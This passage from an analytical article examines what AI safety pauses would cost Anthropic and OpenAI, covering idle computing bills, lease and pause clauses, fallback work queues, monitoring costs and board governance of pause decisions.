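Anthropic's position in its prospectus is similar. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will limit the pace of development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz also finds that the business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. A pause triggered by AI self-improvement would stop work that Anthropic tells investors it needs.

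This may soon matter. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a plan to develop or release a model is safe enough (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the assessment.

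Anthropic does accept shorter delays on its own. The prospectus mentions a delay of more than a month, probably the postponement of a pretraining run to January, EconoTimes reports. The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. It did not mention a risk of running out of money because of idle machines.

A joint pause would reduce the loss to rivals but could raise the idle bill, because other developers would have spare machines too.

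### Contract terms that would lower the bill

Anthropic already gets some flexibility from short-term computing, which made up about half of its computing bill in the third quarter. If a pause idled 30% of its computing, Anthropic could move customers onto the idle machines and return enough short-term machines to offset them, provided suppliers took those back quickly. At the premium estimated earlier, this flexibility cost about $2 billion in the quarter, more than the $1.1 billion idle loss of a 90-day pause. A developer would not buy it just to prepare for a pause, but it would help a developer that needs the extra machines for customers anyway.

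Some real contracts also deliver capacity in stages. At the Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building only when TeraWulf delivers it. The ten-year lease also has two five-year extension options, so Fluidstack does not have to commit to 20 years at the start. But the stages follow the builder's schedule, and a pause does not entitle the tenant to postpone them.

A right to postpone would be more useful. If Anthropic could delay a quarter of its TPU racks by 90 days, it would defer about $550 million of rent. The supplier could lease the racks to someone else in the meantime, at least during a shortage. The lenders would probably object unless they were still paid on time.

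A pause clause would let the tenant suspend part of its rent during a safety pause. Anthropic doesn't appear to have one. The closest provision in its contracts is the right to pay Broadcom's lease fees in interest-bearing notes.

A pause clause could be inexpensive. Suppose it covered 30% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill for up to 90 days, or $2.9 billion of rent. If suppliers expected Anthropic to use the clause once in ten years, and could rent out the machines at half price when it did, they would expect to lose $144 million a year, about 0.4% of the yearly bill. Suppliers would charge more than this because many tenants might pause at once. They would also need an independent check that the pause was for safety, since a tenant with falling sales would be tempted to declare one.

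Subletting rights are common for data centre space, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has similar rights over its reserved chips. These rights are worth most when one developer pauses while the others are short of chips, and least in a joint pause.

### Preparing the work and the machines

A developer can raise r without its suppliers' consent by keeping a queue of fallback work. Safety staff would approve the jobs in advance, and engineers would check that each one ran on the chips it might use. For the 50,000-chip cluster, a 14-day pause cost $24 million when r was 0.5. If a queue cut the lost time to one day, and the fallback work on the other 13 days was worth 80% as much as the training, the loss would be about $12 million.

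Neither company has described such a queue, although Anthropic's system for moving jobs between chips could run one. A queue would avoid the delay OpenAI faced in July and August, when it had to decide job by job what could resume. But a job approved in March may not be safe after a July incident that exposes a flaw nobody had considered. Research jobs also go out of date, so somebody has to keep replacing the ones in the queue.

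Secure research environments reduce s because fewer jobs have to stop. During OpenAI's August pause, Astra training continued wherever security was already good enough. If half of the work that stopped had also been in such environments, the middle estimate of the pause's cost would fall from $126 million to $63 million. Both companies have since tightened security in their training environments.

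If OpenAI's monitoring uses 6% of the company's computing, as in the earlier example, it costs about $2.6 billion a year, compared with $344 million for both of the company's 2026 pauses. The saving in idle time would not justify that expense, so monitoring has to be justified by the harm it prevents. Security that is adequate for one model may also fail with the next. OpenAI's September incident came only a month after the company had strengthened its defences.

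Sharma also proposes that companies "fund the pause". Before approving a launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to cash, financial forecasts and pay. The board would then know beforehand whether the company could afford to stop, though the machines would cost just as much. Anthropic could clearly pass such a test today. Having the money doesn't oblige managers to pause, so Sharma also wants written rules on who can order a pause, who can override it, and what happens to managers who ignore it.
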